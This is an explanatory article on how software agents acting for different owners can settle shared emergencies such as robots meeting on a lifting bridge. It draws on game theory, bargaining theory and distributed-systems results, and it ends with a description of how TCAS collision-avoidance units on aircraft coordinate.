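# How AI agents serving different principals should resolve shared emergencies

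## What a shared emergency is and why it is hard to settle

Software now drives taxis, steers satellites and delivers groceries for many different owners, and the machines it controls get in one another's way. Occasionally two owners both face a large loss unless one of them accepts a much smaller one, and their machines have only seconds or minutes to settle which owner that will be. Game theory describes this choice, and bargaining theory offers rules for dividing the loss. How much a machine may give up on its owner's behalf is a question of law and ethics.

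Suppose two delivery robots, one working for a grocer and the other for an electronics shop, meet halfway across a narrow lifting footbridge. The bridge will open for a boat in thirty seconds, and neither robot can reverse fast enough to get clear. If one tips its load into the canal, they will have room to pass each other. Otherwise, both robots will fall into the water with their loads.

Each robot runs an *agent*, software that chooses and carries out actions for someone else. The grocer and the shop are the *principals*, the people or organisations whose interests the agents serve. A *shared emergency* is a situation in which two or more agents must act jointly before a deadline and at least one of their principals will lose something. To *yield* is to take the action that avoids the worst outcome but causes a loss to one's own principal, which on the bridge means tipping the load. The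 *fallback outcome*, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point, is the result if the agents reach no agreement. Here it is two wrecked robots.

Something similar has already happened in Austin, Texas. A video that circulated in October 2026 shows driverless taxis from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla stuck on one street. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, called it the first three-way showdown on film, after earlier "duels" between two robotaxis. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a post on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, adds that parked cars lined both sides of the street and that the three companies' cars had no way to exchange messages. According to the person filming, the Waymo repeatedly inched forward while Tesla's Cybercab backed up to make room, but the cars remained stuck. In early November, Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab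 sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, described another standoff, which began when a Waymo turned into the wrong lane. These are thin accounts of street footage, and the fallback outcome was a traffic jam in which the only reported loss was time.

The bridge case also differs from the better-known puzzle about self-driving cars and unavoidable harm, in which a single car chooses whom to hit. That car has no other agent to deal with, so its choice follows once its makers have settled what it should value. On the bridge, each agent controls half of the outcome. Even if the grocer judges well which load ought to go, the outcome still depends on the other robot acting to match.

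A shared emergency involves agents that serve different principals, which distinguishes it from a coordination problem within one owner's fleet. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) calls a coordination problem collaborative when the vehicles share a goal, as a company's fleet does, and competitive when each vehicle pursues its own, as at a crossroads. Delivery robots from one company can still get in each other's way. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a cluster of robots from the firm Coco, which blamed an error that made several of them reroute at once. But Coco bore the loss whichever robot backed off, and it could fix the fault alone. Similarly, if both robots on the bridge belonged to Coco, they would sacrifice the less valuable load.

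In ordinary trade, failing to agree usually does less harm. A buyer and a seller who cannot agree on the price of a used car keep their money and car, and can try again tomorrow. Mariani and colleagues distinguish safety (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness (something good eventually happens). By that standard, the Austin taxis stayed safe but made no progress. On the bridge, the deadline makes doing nothing unsafe, because a robot that stands still ends up in the canal.

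### The game of chicken

In rough numbers, a principal's loss at the bridge is 2 for a lost load, 10 for a lost robot and its load, and 0 for an intact crossing. Each cell lists the grocer's result first.

| | Shop's robot yields | Shop's robot holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Grocer's robot yields** | −2, −2 | −2, 0 |
| **Grocer's robot holds** | 0, −2 | −10, −10 |

Game theorists call this structure *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each side does best by holding while the other yields, and worst when both hold. (In most textbook versions two drivers who both swerve do slightly better than one who swerves alone. Two robots that both yield just waste a load.)

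A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Chicken has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which nobody randomises. Either the grocer's robot yields and the shop's robot holds, or the other way round. Both are fine for the pair, with a total loss of 2. They differ only in who bears that loss, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them.

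Knowing the other side's aims is not enough to settle a shared emergency. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) describes a case in which debris blocks one self-driving car's lane. The blocked car can wait or cross illegally into the path of an oncoming car, which can keep its speed or accelerate. Even though each car has a full description of the other's priorities, there are still two equilibria. The paper proposes that the cars announce what they will do, or that all cars follow one convention.

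Without either, there is a third equilibrium, in which both robots act unpredictably. If the shop's robot holds with probability *p*, the grocer loses 10*p* on average when its own robot holds and 2 for certain when it yields. These losses are equal at *p* = 1/5, and the same calculation applies to the shop. When each robot holds one time in five, both hold in 1 meeting out of 25, and both robots are wrecked. Both yield in 16 out of 25, and a load goes to waste. Exactly one yields in the remaining 8. Each principal loses 2 on average, the same as if its robot yielded every time.

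This mixed equilibrium does not direct the loss towards the less valuable load. If the value of the grocer's load rises to 4, so that a wreck costs the grocer 12, the grocer's robot still holds one time in five, but the shop's robot now holds one time in three, because that rate leaves the grocer indifferent. Nobody has to program the robots to choose at random, since John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that small private differences in costs can produce the same pattern. Each agent follows a fixed rule based on its own costs, but the other side cannot see those costs, so the agent's choice looks random to it.

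### What a traffic light does

A signal that both robots can see prevents the wrecks. *Correlated Equilibrium*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a traffic light as a fair randomising device that tells one driver to go and the other to wait. With such a light on the bridge, neither robot gains by disobeying. A robot that sees "yield" can infer that the other sees "hold", so disobeying would raise its principal's loss from 2 to 10. A robot that sees "hold" would throw away a load by disobeying. Each principal's average loss falls from 2 to 1.

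Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gave the general condition. A device draws a pair of recommendations at random and shows each player its own. The result is a *correlated equilibrium* if, for every action *a* that the device may recommend to a player and every alternative *b*,

Σₛ *p*(*a*, *s*) · [*u*(*a*, *s*) − *u*(*b*, *s*)] ≥ 0,

where *s* runs over the recommendations the other player might have received, *p* is the probability of the pair and *u* is the player's payoff. In words, obeying is at least as good as disobeying, given what the recommendation reveals about the other side.

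A signal can sometimes help players more by telling each one only its own part, whereas a traffic light also reveals the other's. In Aumann's version of chicken, both players get 6 if both yield and 0 if both hold. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The mixed equilibrium gives each player an average of 4⅔, and a coin toss between the two pure equilibria gives 4½. Suppose instead that a device chooses with equal probability among "both yield", "only the first yields" and "only the second yields", and tells each player only its own part. A player told to yield knows there is an even chance that the other will hold, so obeying gives an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and disobeying gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3½. Both players obey, and the average payoff rises to 5. This works only in games where the players gain something when both yield, as when two cars both slow down, so it would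 not help the robots.

A light can also be unreliable. On the bridge, a robot told to hold should obey only if the chance that the other robot was also told to hold is below one in five. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* summarises work on such lights by the physicists Adriana Correia and Henk Stoof. They found equilibria in which players follow the light only some of the time. In some cases these are the best equilibria available, even though always following the light would also be stable.

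It is just as dangerous for cars to interpret a working traffic light differently. In another of Phan-Minh and colleagues' examples, two cars approach a yellow light. One wrongly predicts that the light is about to turn red, assumes that the other car predicts the same, and slows down. The other correctly predicts that the light will stay yellow, assumes that the first car agrees, and drives on, causing a collision. Each car made the right choice for the situation it believed they were both in.

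### Four obstacles

Most places where agents meet have no traffic light, and the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on what the loads are worth. To do better, agents have to communicate, which is difficult for several reasons.

One difficulty is the deadline. Thirty seconds leaves no time to consult the grocer, so the agent must already have any authority it needs to give up a load. Time pressure also rewards stalling, because the side that would lose less in a wreck can risk waiting longer. Bargaining theory has formal rules for how much that advantage should count.

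Messages also get lost, which is a problem in principle as well as in practice. The standard illustration is the two generals problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone is defeated. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn" but will not move without knowing that the message arrived. General B acknowledges it, but then needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

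No number of acknowledgements is enough. With no messages delivered, a joint attack is impossible. Suppose *k* delivered messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the receiver must also attack whether or not it arrives. So *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Halpern and Moses trace the failure to a lack of *common knowledge*, which requires both generals to know of the attack, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one layer.

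The same reasoning applies to the robots. *Common knowledge revisited* states the general result that, where messages can fail, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would do so without any communication. A convention fixed in advance, such as having the northbound robot yield, still works because it needs no messages. But the robots have no guaranteed way to switch away from that convention on a day when the northbound load is especially valuable.

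Two agents can come close to guaranteed agreement if they accept a small chance of disagreement. Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes a randomised version of the generals' problem that does this. One side secretly draws a number between 1 and *R*, the number of rounds of messages, and includes it in its messages. Each side counts the layers of confirmation it has received and attacks only if its count reaches that number. The two counts differ by at most one, so the sides disagree only when the secret number equals the higher count, which has a probability of at most 1/*R*. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) proves that no method can lower this worst-case risk. Ten rounds a second for ten seconds would leave a risk of 1%.

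That bound assumes an opponent who picks which messages to destroy, and ordinary interference is milder. If each message fails independently one time in a hundred, three copies will all fail about once in a million. Real radio losses tend to come in bursts, so the practical risk probably lies between that figure and the bound. A designer can also choose what happens when a message is lost. The rule can be that a robot holds only if it has received a promise to yield and has made no such promise itself, and that every robot keeps its promise to yield. A lost message can then make both robots yield, so that a second load is lost, but it cannot cause a wreck.

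Private information also makes a shared emergency hard to settle. Suppose the grocer is carrying bread worth 1, the shop is carrying laptops worth 6, and one load must go into the canal. Tossing a fair coin would lose 3.5 on average, while always dumping the bread would lose 1. But to choose the bread, the agents must compare values that only their own principals know, and each side gains by exaggerating.

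That leads to distrust, although a promise to yield needs little trust. Once the other robot believes the promise and holds, the robot that made it loses 2 by yielding and 10 by holding too. But a threat to hold works the same way. In the drivers' version, someone who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. A company could do this for its whole fleet by announcing that its robots never yield, and two companies that both did so would wreck robots every time theirs met this way. Nobody watching in Austin could tell whether the Waymo that kept inching forward was following such a policy or had failed to plan a way out.

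Trust in the signal matters too. Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, review laboratory games in which a mediator recommends moves to people. In one experiment with the game of chicken, players followed about 75% of the recommendations that were in their interest to follow and 53% of those that were not. In experiments with a related game, players obeyed less as the payoffs became more unequal. Software can obey every time, but people decide what it will obey, and they have the most reason to refuse when the losses are very unequal.

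### Who acts, who pays, who checks

People arguing about such cases often confuse three questions. The first is who acts, meaning which robot tips its load in the next thirty seconds. The second is who finally pays, which can have a different answer. The grocer's robot may tip the bread because bread is cheap, and the shop may reimburse the grocer the next day, a transfer known as a *side payment*. The third is who checks the evidence on whether the laptops were really laptops and whether both agents did what they had promised.

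Some apparent disagreements shrink once we separate the question of who should act from the question of who should pay. Someone who wants the least total harm is mostly answering the first, and someone who wants equal shares is mostly answering the second, so both can get what they want in the bridge case. An agent bound to protect its own principal might also accept that arrangement if the refund is reliable.

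The agents have to act before the bridge opens, but payment and checking can take weeks, provided the agents leave a record and someone has written down beforehand what each of them owed the other. Phan-Minh and colleagues define blame in terms of such commitments. An agent is blameworthy when it breaks its own guarantee, so that another agent's assumptions fail and harm results. Payment and checking still affect how the agents act in the emergency, since a grocer who expects no refund has little reason to let its robot tip the bread.

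## How bargaining theory divides a loss

The two robots on the bridge stood to lose equal amounts, so the losses gave no reason to favour either one. In this version their values differ, and all figures are in hundreds of dollars. Robot A is worth 60 and carries a load worth 40. Robot B is worth 50 and carries a load worth 10. With no agreement, both fall into the canal, and A's principal loses 100 while B's loses 60. If A yields, its principal loses 40 and B's loses nothing. If B yields, its principal loses 10 and A's loses nothing.

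Most people would have B tip its load, since 10 is less than 40. Some well-known rules from bargaining theory give other answers, and under one of them A yields every time.

### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes a negotiation by its *feasible set* and its *disagreement point*. The feasible set contains every pair of results the parties could agree on, written as one number for each party. The disagreement point is the result if they fail to agree, which here is −100 for A and −60 for B. Agreement has to be unanimous, so either party can bring about the disagreement point alone. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one pair from the feasible set.

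Most of these rules work with gains over the fallback outcome instead of losses:

| | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 60 | 60 |
| **B yields** | 100 | 50 |

The agents can also agree on a lottery. If A yields with probability *p* and B yields otherwise, A gains 100 − 40*p* on average and B gains 50 + 10*p*. A's expected loss is 40*p* and B's is 10(1 − *p*). Nash allowed for lotteries from the start and remarked that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who benefits.

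In this model, two negotiations with the same numbers must get the same solution, however else they differ (Kıbrıs, 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). If B's robot had rolled onto the bridge against a red signal, the table would be the same, and so would the solution. Nash also assumed that each party knows the other's preferences and that neither can affect the other without consent. The second assumption fails on the bridge because B can ruin A by standing still, and much of the trouble with threats comes from this failure.

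### Three rules and their axioms

The *Nash solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains. Here the product is

(100 − 40*p*)(50 + 10*p*) = 5000 − 1000*p* − 400*p*²,

which falls as *p* rises. The best choice is therefore *p* = 0, and B always yields.

Multiplying gains looks arbitrary, but Nash proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- *Pareto optimality*: no other agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other.
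- *Symmetry*: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the units in which one party measures its results does not change the agreement.
- *Contraction independence*: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains available, it remains the choice.

The robots' numbers illustrate the proof. Scale invariance lets us divide A's gains by 100 and B's by 50, so "B yields" becomes the point (1, 1) and "A yields" becomes (0.6, 1.2). Each pair adds up to 2 or less. Suppose the parties could instead have any two gains that add up to 2 or less. This larger problem is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality together require (1, 1). That point is still available when the added options are removed, so by contraction independence it is also the answer to the real problem.

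Contraction independence is the axiom that people dispute. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it and arrived at a different rule. Their solution starts from the most each party could gain from any agreement that the other would still accept, which is 100 for A and 60 for B. Each party then receives the same fraction of its maximum:

(100 − 40*p*)/100 = (50 + 10*p*)/60.

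This gives *p* = 5/17, or about 0.29. A gains 88.2 and B gains 52.9, and both figures are about 88% of the maximum.

The replacement axiom is *individual monotonicity*. A party should not end up worse off when the feasible set grows but the most the other party could get stays the same. The Nash solution can violate this, so that improving a robot leaves its owner worse off. Suppose that tipping the load damages B's robot, so that B loses 30 by yielding instead of 10. Under the Nash solution, B yields one time in four, for an expected loss of 7.5. B's principal then fits a better tipping mechanism, which reduces the loss from yielding to 10. B now yields every time and loses 10. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the same improvement cuts B's expected loss from 13.3 to 7.1, and A does better too.

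That rule can also give odd results. Suppose the agents have settled on a lottery in which A yields with probability 0.29, and a regulator then forbids any lottery in which A yields more than half the time. The ban should not affect them, since their lottery is still allowed. But it lowers B's maximum gain from 60 to 55, which moves the solution to about 0.16.

The *egalitarian solution*, which Ehud Kalai characterised in 1977, is the best agreement at which both parties gain equally. Setting 100 − 40*p* equal to 50 + 10*p* gives *p* = 1, so A yields every time and both parties gain 60. The pair loses 40 at the bridge when it could have lost 10. The rule is not scale invariant, but according to Kıbrıs it has the strongest monotonicity property of the three, since no party ever loses when the feasible set grows.

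Two other rules are common in practice. One minimises the total loss without regard to the disagreement point. The other equalises expected losses, which requires 40*p* = 10(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.2.

| Rule | *p* (A yields) | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total loss | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Nash | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal expected losses | 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
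| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.29 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 18.8 |
| Equal gains | 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Equal gains and equal losses give very different results in the table because they use different starting points. Equal gains are measured from the wreck, which makes A look like the lucky one because it has been spared a loss of 100. Equal losses are measured from the moment before the robots met, when there are only two losses to share out. Bargaining theory in its usual form can't start from that earlier moment, because it requires at least one agreement that leaves both parties better off than where they started.

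### Comparing one principal's loss with another's

So far the two columns of losses have been in the same units, and some of the solutions depend on this. Doubling all of B's losses, as if each unit mattered twice as much to B's principal, leaves the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions unchanged. But the egalitarian solution moves from *p* = 1 to *p* = 0, so B always yields instead of A. Equal expected losses now requires *p* = 1/3.

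Scale-invariant rules need no exchange rate between principals, but they are not necessarily safer, because they can't take a good rate into account when there is one. In Nash's barter example, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but their scales are arbitrary, so nobody can say whether Bill did better. Anyone who has to justify a protocol to the public will probably need to make that kind of comparison. Binmore (2007) argues in *The Origins of Fair Play* that people can't make fairness judgements at all without a rate at which one person's units trade against another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) adds that many philosophers think setting such a rate already involves a moral judgement.

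Money is the obvious way to compare losses of things like bread and laptops. Nash accepted it as an approximation when a party's satisfaction rises roughly in proportion to the sum, which is reasonable when the sums are small for both sides. The approximation gets worse as one side gets poorer. Losing a robot may barely affect a supermarket chain but put a two-person courier firm out of business.

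The courier does badly under the scale-invariant rules. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over a tariff that the country wants to keep high. If both sides are risk-neutral, the Nash solution is a tariff of one half of the maximum. If the country becomes risk-averse, so that its satisfaction rises with the square root of the tariff, the Nash solution drops to one third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also drops, to 0.38 of the maximum. In bargains like this, the more risk-averse party gets less, and by the rules' standard that outcome correctly reflects its preferences.

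### Lotteries and payments

A load cannot be half tipped, so without money the agents can divide the loss only by lottery, and only if both accept a random draw that neither controls. One principal still bears the whole loss after the draw. Under the equal-loss lottery, A's expected loss of 8 means a one-in-five chance of losing 40. That average doesn't help a courier that crosses the bridge once, but a company with thousands of crossings a year can treat 8 as its actual loss.

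The lottery also sometimes sends the more valuable load into the canal. If one party would lose *a* by yielding and the other would lose *b*, the lottery that equalises expected losses gives each an expected loss of *ab*/(*a* + *b*), for a total of 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). When *a* and *b* are equal, this total is the smallest possible. If the smaller loss stays fixed and the larger one grows, the total rises towards twice the smaller loss but never exceeds it. For the robots, the expected total is 16, when it could be 10.

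A side payment avoids that waste. B tips its load, which costs 10, and A pays B 5. Each principal then loses 5 instead of the 8 it would lose under the lottery.

The bargaining solutions give a different price. With payments available, the best agreement is always for B to yield, and the total gain is 100 + 50 = 150. The feasible set is now symmetric, since every unit that A gives up goes to B, so the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give each side 75. B gains 50 by yielding, so A must pay B 25 to bring its gain to 75. A's principal therefore loses 25. B's principal loses a load worth 10 but receives 25, so it ends up 15 better off than before the robots met.

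So B earns income from the emergency under the payment that bargaining theory recommends. Both parties would still accept it, because A is better off paying anything up to 100 than having a wreck, and B would accept far less than 25 and would even pay up to 50 to tip its own load.

### Threat advantage

The payment of 25 has two parts. The first is 5, half of B's cost of yielding, which is what equal sharing requires. The second is 20, half the difference between the fallback losses of 100 and 60. This second part is B's *threat advantage*, the gain a party gets because the fallback outcome hurts it less than it hurts the other. If both principals stood to lose 100 in a wreck, the payment would be 5. In that case, equalizing gains and equalizing expected losses would both give *p* = 0.2 without payments.

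The Nash solution isn't immune either, even though it had B yield every time in the original case. Suppose B's principal fits a flotation collar, so that a fall costs B 20 instead of 60. B's gains shrink to 20 if A yields and 10 if B does. If *p* is the probability that A yields, the product becomes (100 − 40*p*)(10 + 10*p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.75. A now tips the more valuable load three times out of four because a fall would cost B less. With payments, B still yields, but A's payment to B rises from 25 to 45.

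A collar prevents some damage, but the same arithmetic can also reward a threat to make the damage worse. If A fits a collar too and cuts its fallback loss to 50 while B's is still 60, the payment falls to zero. B could then program its robot to ram and puncture A's collar whenever talks fail. If this raised A's fallback loss back to 100 and B's to 65, the payment would rise to 22.5 without the robot having to ram anything. *Pay to change lanes* (Lin, Li and Jabari, 2019) sets out the general principle for cars that pay for gaps in traffic, which is that each side's best threat maximises its own fallback result minus the other's. The paper assigns both cars the same large loss in a crash, which cancels the advantage, but a lorry and a motorcycle would have unequal losses.

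Philosophers have argued about threat advantage since Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, used game theory to arbitrate between two musicians. Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live next to each other and can hear each other play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their preferences on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Luke's payoff | Matthew's payoff |
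|---|---|---|
| **Only Luke plays** | 1 | 2/9 |
| **Only Matthew plays** | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Both play** | 0 | 1/9 |
| **Neither plays** | 1/6 | 0 |

Luke and Matthew would each most like to play alone. Luke's worst outcome is both playing at once, while Matthew's is silence. If they fail to agree, both play, which hurts Luke more. Braithwaite's arbitration gave Matthew 26 of every 43 evenings. On the payoffs in the table, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give him 7 of every 11, and the Nash solution 13 of every 14.

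Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, challenged this reasoning by changing the instruments. If Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas, the same reasoning makes it fair for Matthew to drum whenever he likes. "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls wrote. He objected that starting from the parties' actual preferences and positions lets in factors that a fair procedure should exclude. He did not dispute the mathematics, or its use in describing how amoral egoists behave.

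He proposed that people settle their principles before they know the particular cases, as if an enemy were going to assign each of them a place. The robots' principals could do something similar by supposing that each is equally likely to be A or B. The average loss per principal is then half the total in the earlier table: 5 under the least-total rule, 8 with equal expected losses, 9.4 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 20 with equal gains. Without knowing their places, they would all want B to yield. A principal who expected an enemy to choose its place would also want the payment of 5, which makes both places equally good. A payment of 25 does not change the average, but it needlessly makes A's place worse.

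Studtmann (2025), in *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, tries to answer the objection within bargaining theory by replacing the disagreement point. A moral rule gives each party a right to the highest fallback it could have, which equalises bargaining power before the parties divide any surplus. The resulting solution is sometimes unattainable, so Studtmann treats it as an ideal for practical rules to approximate. The useful point for a protocol designer is that the fallback in the formula need not be what would actually happen without an agreement.

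The usual objection to Rawls is that stronger parties will not agree to his terms. Binmore holds that fairness norms that work in practice help to balance power but cannot replace it, because an arrangement without outside enforcement lasts only if each party does best by keeping to it. B would therefore abandon a scheme that ignored B's advantage.

In this one emergency, an arrangement has to respect hardly any advantage, because B will accept every arrangement discussed so far rather than lose 60. Repeated dealings set tighter limits. Binmore explains the *folk theorem*, by which patient players who can monitor each other can sustain any arrangement that leaves each at least as well off as the worst punishment the others can impose. If the same robots meet every day in the same roles, the worst that B can do to A in the long run is to hold every time. A would then yield and lose 40 rather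 than suffer a wreck. The worst that A can do to B is to make it lose 10. If B yields each day, any payment from A to B between 0 and 40 keeps both robots within those limits. Payments of 5 and 25 therefore both qualify, and the size of the wreck no longer affects the calculation.

The reply has more force when a company is deciding whether to join at all. Suppose B's principal runs armoured robots that everyone already avoids. It loses nothing now, so a scheme under which it loses 5 per meeting would leave it worse off. The members could offer it better terms, stop yielding to outsiders, or ask a regulator to make membership compulsory. Binmore's example of effective exclusion is the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand each other stones without written contracts because anyone suspected of cheating is shut out afterwards. A threat advantage may therefore be a reason to make joining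 more attractive or staying out less attractive. But it is a poor reason to include the damage from a wreck in the formula for each meeting, because that would reward companies for building machines that are frightening to meet.

### Delay and deadlines

The solutions above describe the outcome of bargaining but not the process. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the process. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and the pie is worth less to them after each refusal. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the fractions of the pie's value that remain for the first and second proposer after one round of delay.

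Suppose that the first proposer, when it is its turn, can secure a share *x*. If the second player refuses and makes a counter-offer, it must leave the first player *d*₁*x*, so it would keep 1 − *d*₁*x*. Because of the delay, that is worth only *d*₂(1 − *d*₁*x*) now. The first player offers exactly this much and keeps the rest:

1 − *x* = *d*₂(1 − *d*₁*x*), so *x* = (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

The second player accepts at once. Delay shapes the result although nobody actually delays.

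On the bridge, each further round of bargaining might carry a risk that the boat arrives and the bridge opens. If that risk is 10%, each extra round leaves both agents with 0.9 of the expected value, and the first proposer gets 1/1.9, or 52.6%, of the gain of 150. A pays about 21 if its agent proposes first and about 29 if B's does. Faster messages reduce the risk per round, which brings both payments closer to 25. Kıbrıs reports the general result, by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky in 1986, that the outcome converges on the Nash solution as the players become more patient.

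Unequal costs of delay move the split further from even. If each round of delay costs A 10% of the value and B 20%, and A proposes first, A gets 71% of the gain, so B tips its load and also pays A about 7. When each round costs a fixed amount instead, Rubinstein found that the player with the lower cost takes nearly everything, even if the difference is tiny. If a round costs A 2 and B 1, and A proposes first, A keeps 1 of the 150 and pays B 99.

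Rubinstein's model lets players bargain indefinitely, but the robots have a fixed deadline, which gives the bargaining power to whoever makes the last offer that can still be answered. If B makes that offer, it can demand 99, because A would otherwise lose 100. If A makes it, A can demand that B tip its load and also pay 49, which leaves B losing 59 instead of 60. Each agent therefore has a reason to hold back its offer until the final moment, when one lost message would wreck both robots. A protocol that fixes the order of messages and settles on a default division well before the deadline removes most of the reward for stalling.

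Smaller details of the procedure also affect the split. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) analyzes a game in which both players can publicly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As that cost approaches zero and the number of rounds grows, the advantage passes from the first proposer to the second. With the same 10% risk per round, the first proposer's share falls from 52.6% to 47.4%. Alternating offers alone therefore don't reliably produce a fair split.

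### Commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked which of two trucks full of dynamite backs up when they meet on a road wide enough for one, a question close to the robots'. He answered that a bargainer can win by giving up its own freedom, like a driver who throws away the steering wheel. If B uses this tactic, A loses 40, provided that B really is bound to hold and that A finds out in time.

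Schelling described several ways for a negotiator to commit to a position. Negotiators can stake their reputation on a public position. If they are known to be unreachable, they can't be persuaded to change position. A principal can also send a representative who has fixed instructions and no authority to change them. An automated agent is almost by design this kind of representative, since nobody can rewrite its software in thirty seconds. B's principal could publish the relevant lines of code and let A's agent read them.

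But A's principal can do the same, and whoever commits first wins. So each has a reason to commit earlier, first before the robots meet, then before they leave the warehouse, and finally when the company writes its policy. The earlier a company commits, the less it knows about what the other has done. Both fleets can therefore end up committed to never yielding, because each company expected the other to adapt.

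The companies' choice of whether to commit is the game of chicken again, at an earlier stage. Suppose that if neither company commits, the agents use the lottery that gives each principal an average loss of 8, and if exactly one commits, the other yields. In the equilibrium where both companies choose unpredictably, A's company commits with probability 4/29 (about 14%) and B's with probability 2/17 (about 12%). Both commit in about 1.6% of cases. A's average loss is 11.8 and B's is 8.3. Each would lose only 8 if commitment were impossible, so the option to commit leaves both worse off.

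The risk of breakdown gives bargainers some reason to limit their demands. Rasmusen models bargainers who choose how tough to be, where more toughness brings a larger share but a higher risk of breakdown. The bargainer with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so less reason to be tough, which moves the division back towards the middle. This effect depends on bargainers being able to ease off, which a company that has hard-coded "never yield" can't do.

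Companies can also make a conditional commitment, binding their agents to follow a common protocol with any agent that is also bound by it. Two companies that both do this get the protocol's division, regardless of when they committed. It is harder to decide how to respond to a company that has already sworn never to yield. If A also refuses to yield, it loses 100 to deny B a saving of 10. A can make the policy unprofitable with a much smaller loss by yielding and then demanding payment, or by refusing to yield to that company's robots at later meetings where a standoff only wastes time.

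## Aircraft: two computers agree which one climbs

Airliners have used a fixed protocol, with no bargaining, for one kind of shared emergency since 1990. When two of them are about to collide, a computer on each aircraft advises its pilots to climb or descend, and the computers exchange messages so that they don't both choose the same direction. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar's *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* describes this system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), as the worldwide standard for crewed aircraft. It is not quite an agent, because it chooses a manoeuvre but leaves the pilots to fly it. That separation contributed to a collision in 2002 that killed 71 people.

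Work on such systems began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, early designs proved impractical partly because two aircraft need a reliable radio link to coordinate their manoeuvres.

### How the aircraft pick opposite directions

Each TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. The unit calculates from successive replies how fast the other aircraft is approaching and whether it is climbing or descending.

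The unit decides when to warn the pilots mainly by estimating the seconds left until the closest approach, which it calculates by dividing the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, it issues a "traffic advisory" at 48 seconds, which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft, and a "resolution advisory" at 35 seconds, which tells them what to do. Two airliners closing at 900 knots cover a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so the warnings come at 12 and 8.75 nautical miles. The unit also uses a minimum distance, because aircraft that converge slowly can be dangerously close while the estimated time is still long. In either case, the aircraft must also be close in height, or about to be.

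To choose a direction, the unit projects the other aircraft's path to the closest approach and compares the effects of climbing and descending. It assumes that the pilots react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which moves the aircraft roughly 700 feet in the remaining 30 seconds. The unit normally picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap. But if the aircraft can get a sufficient gap without crossing the other's altitude, it picks that direction, even when crossing would leave more room. It then gives the least disruptive advice that achieves a sufficient gap, which may be as mild as "do not descend".

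The unit sends its choice to the other aircraft once a second for as long as the advisory lasts. The message restricts the other aircraft's choice, so if one unit has chosen to climb, the other may not choose an upward manoeuvre. Before choosing, each unit checks whether it has received such a message, and if so it picks the opposite direction to the sender's. It still chooses the strength of its own manoeuvre.

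Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier and chooses first. It chooses whether its aircraft will climb or descend based on the gap this will create, and the airline's preferences play no part. Nobody therefore has a reason to race to choose first, unlike in Schelling's truck example, where the driver who commits first gains an advantage.

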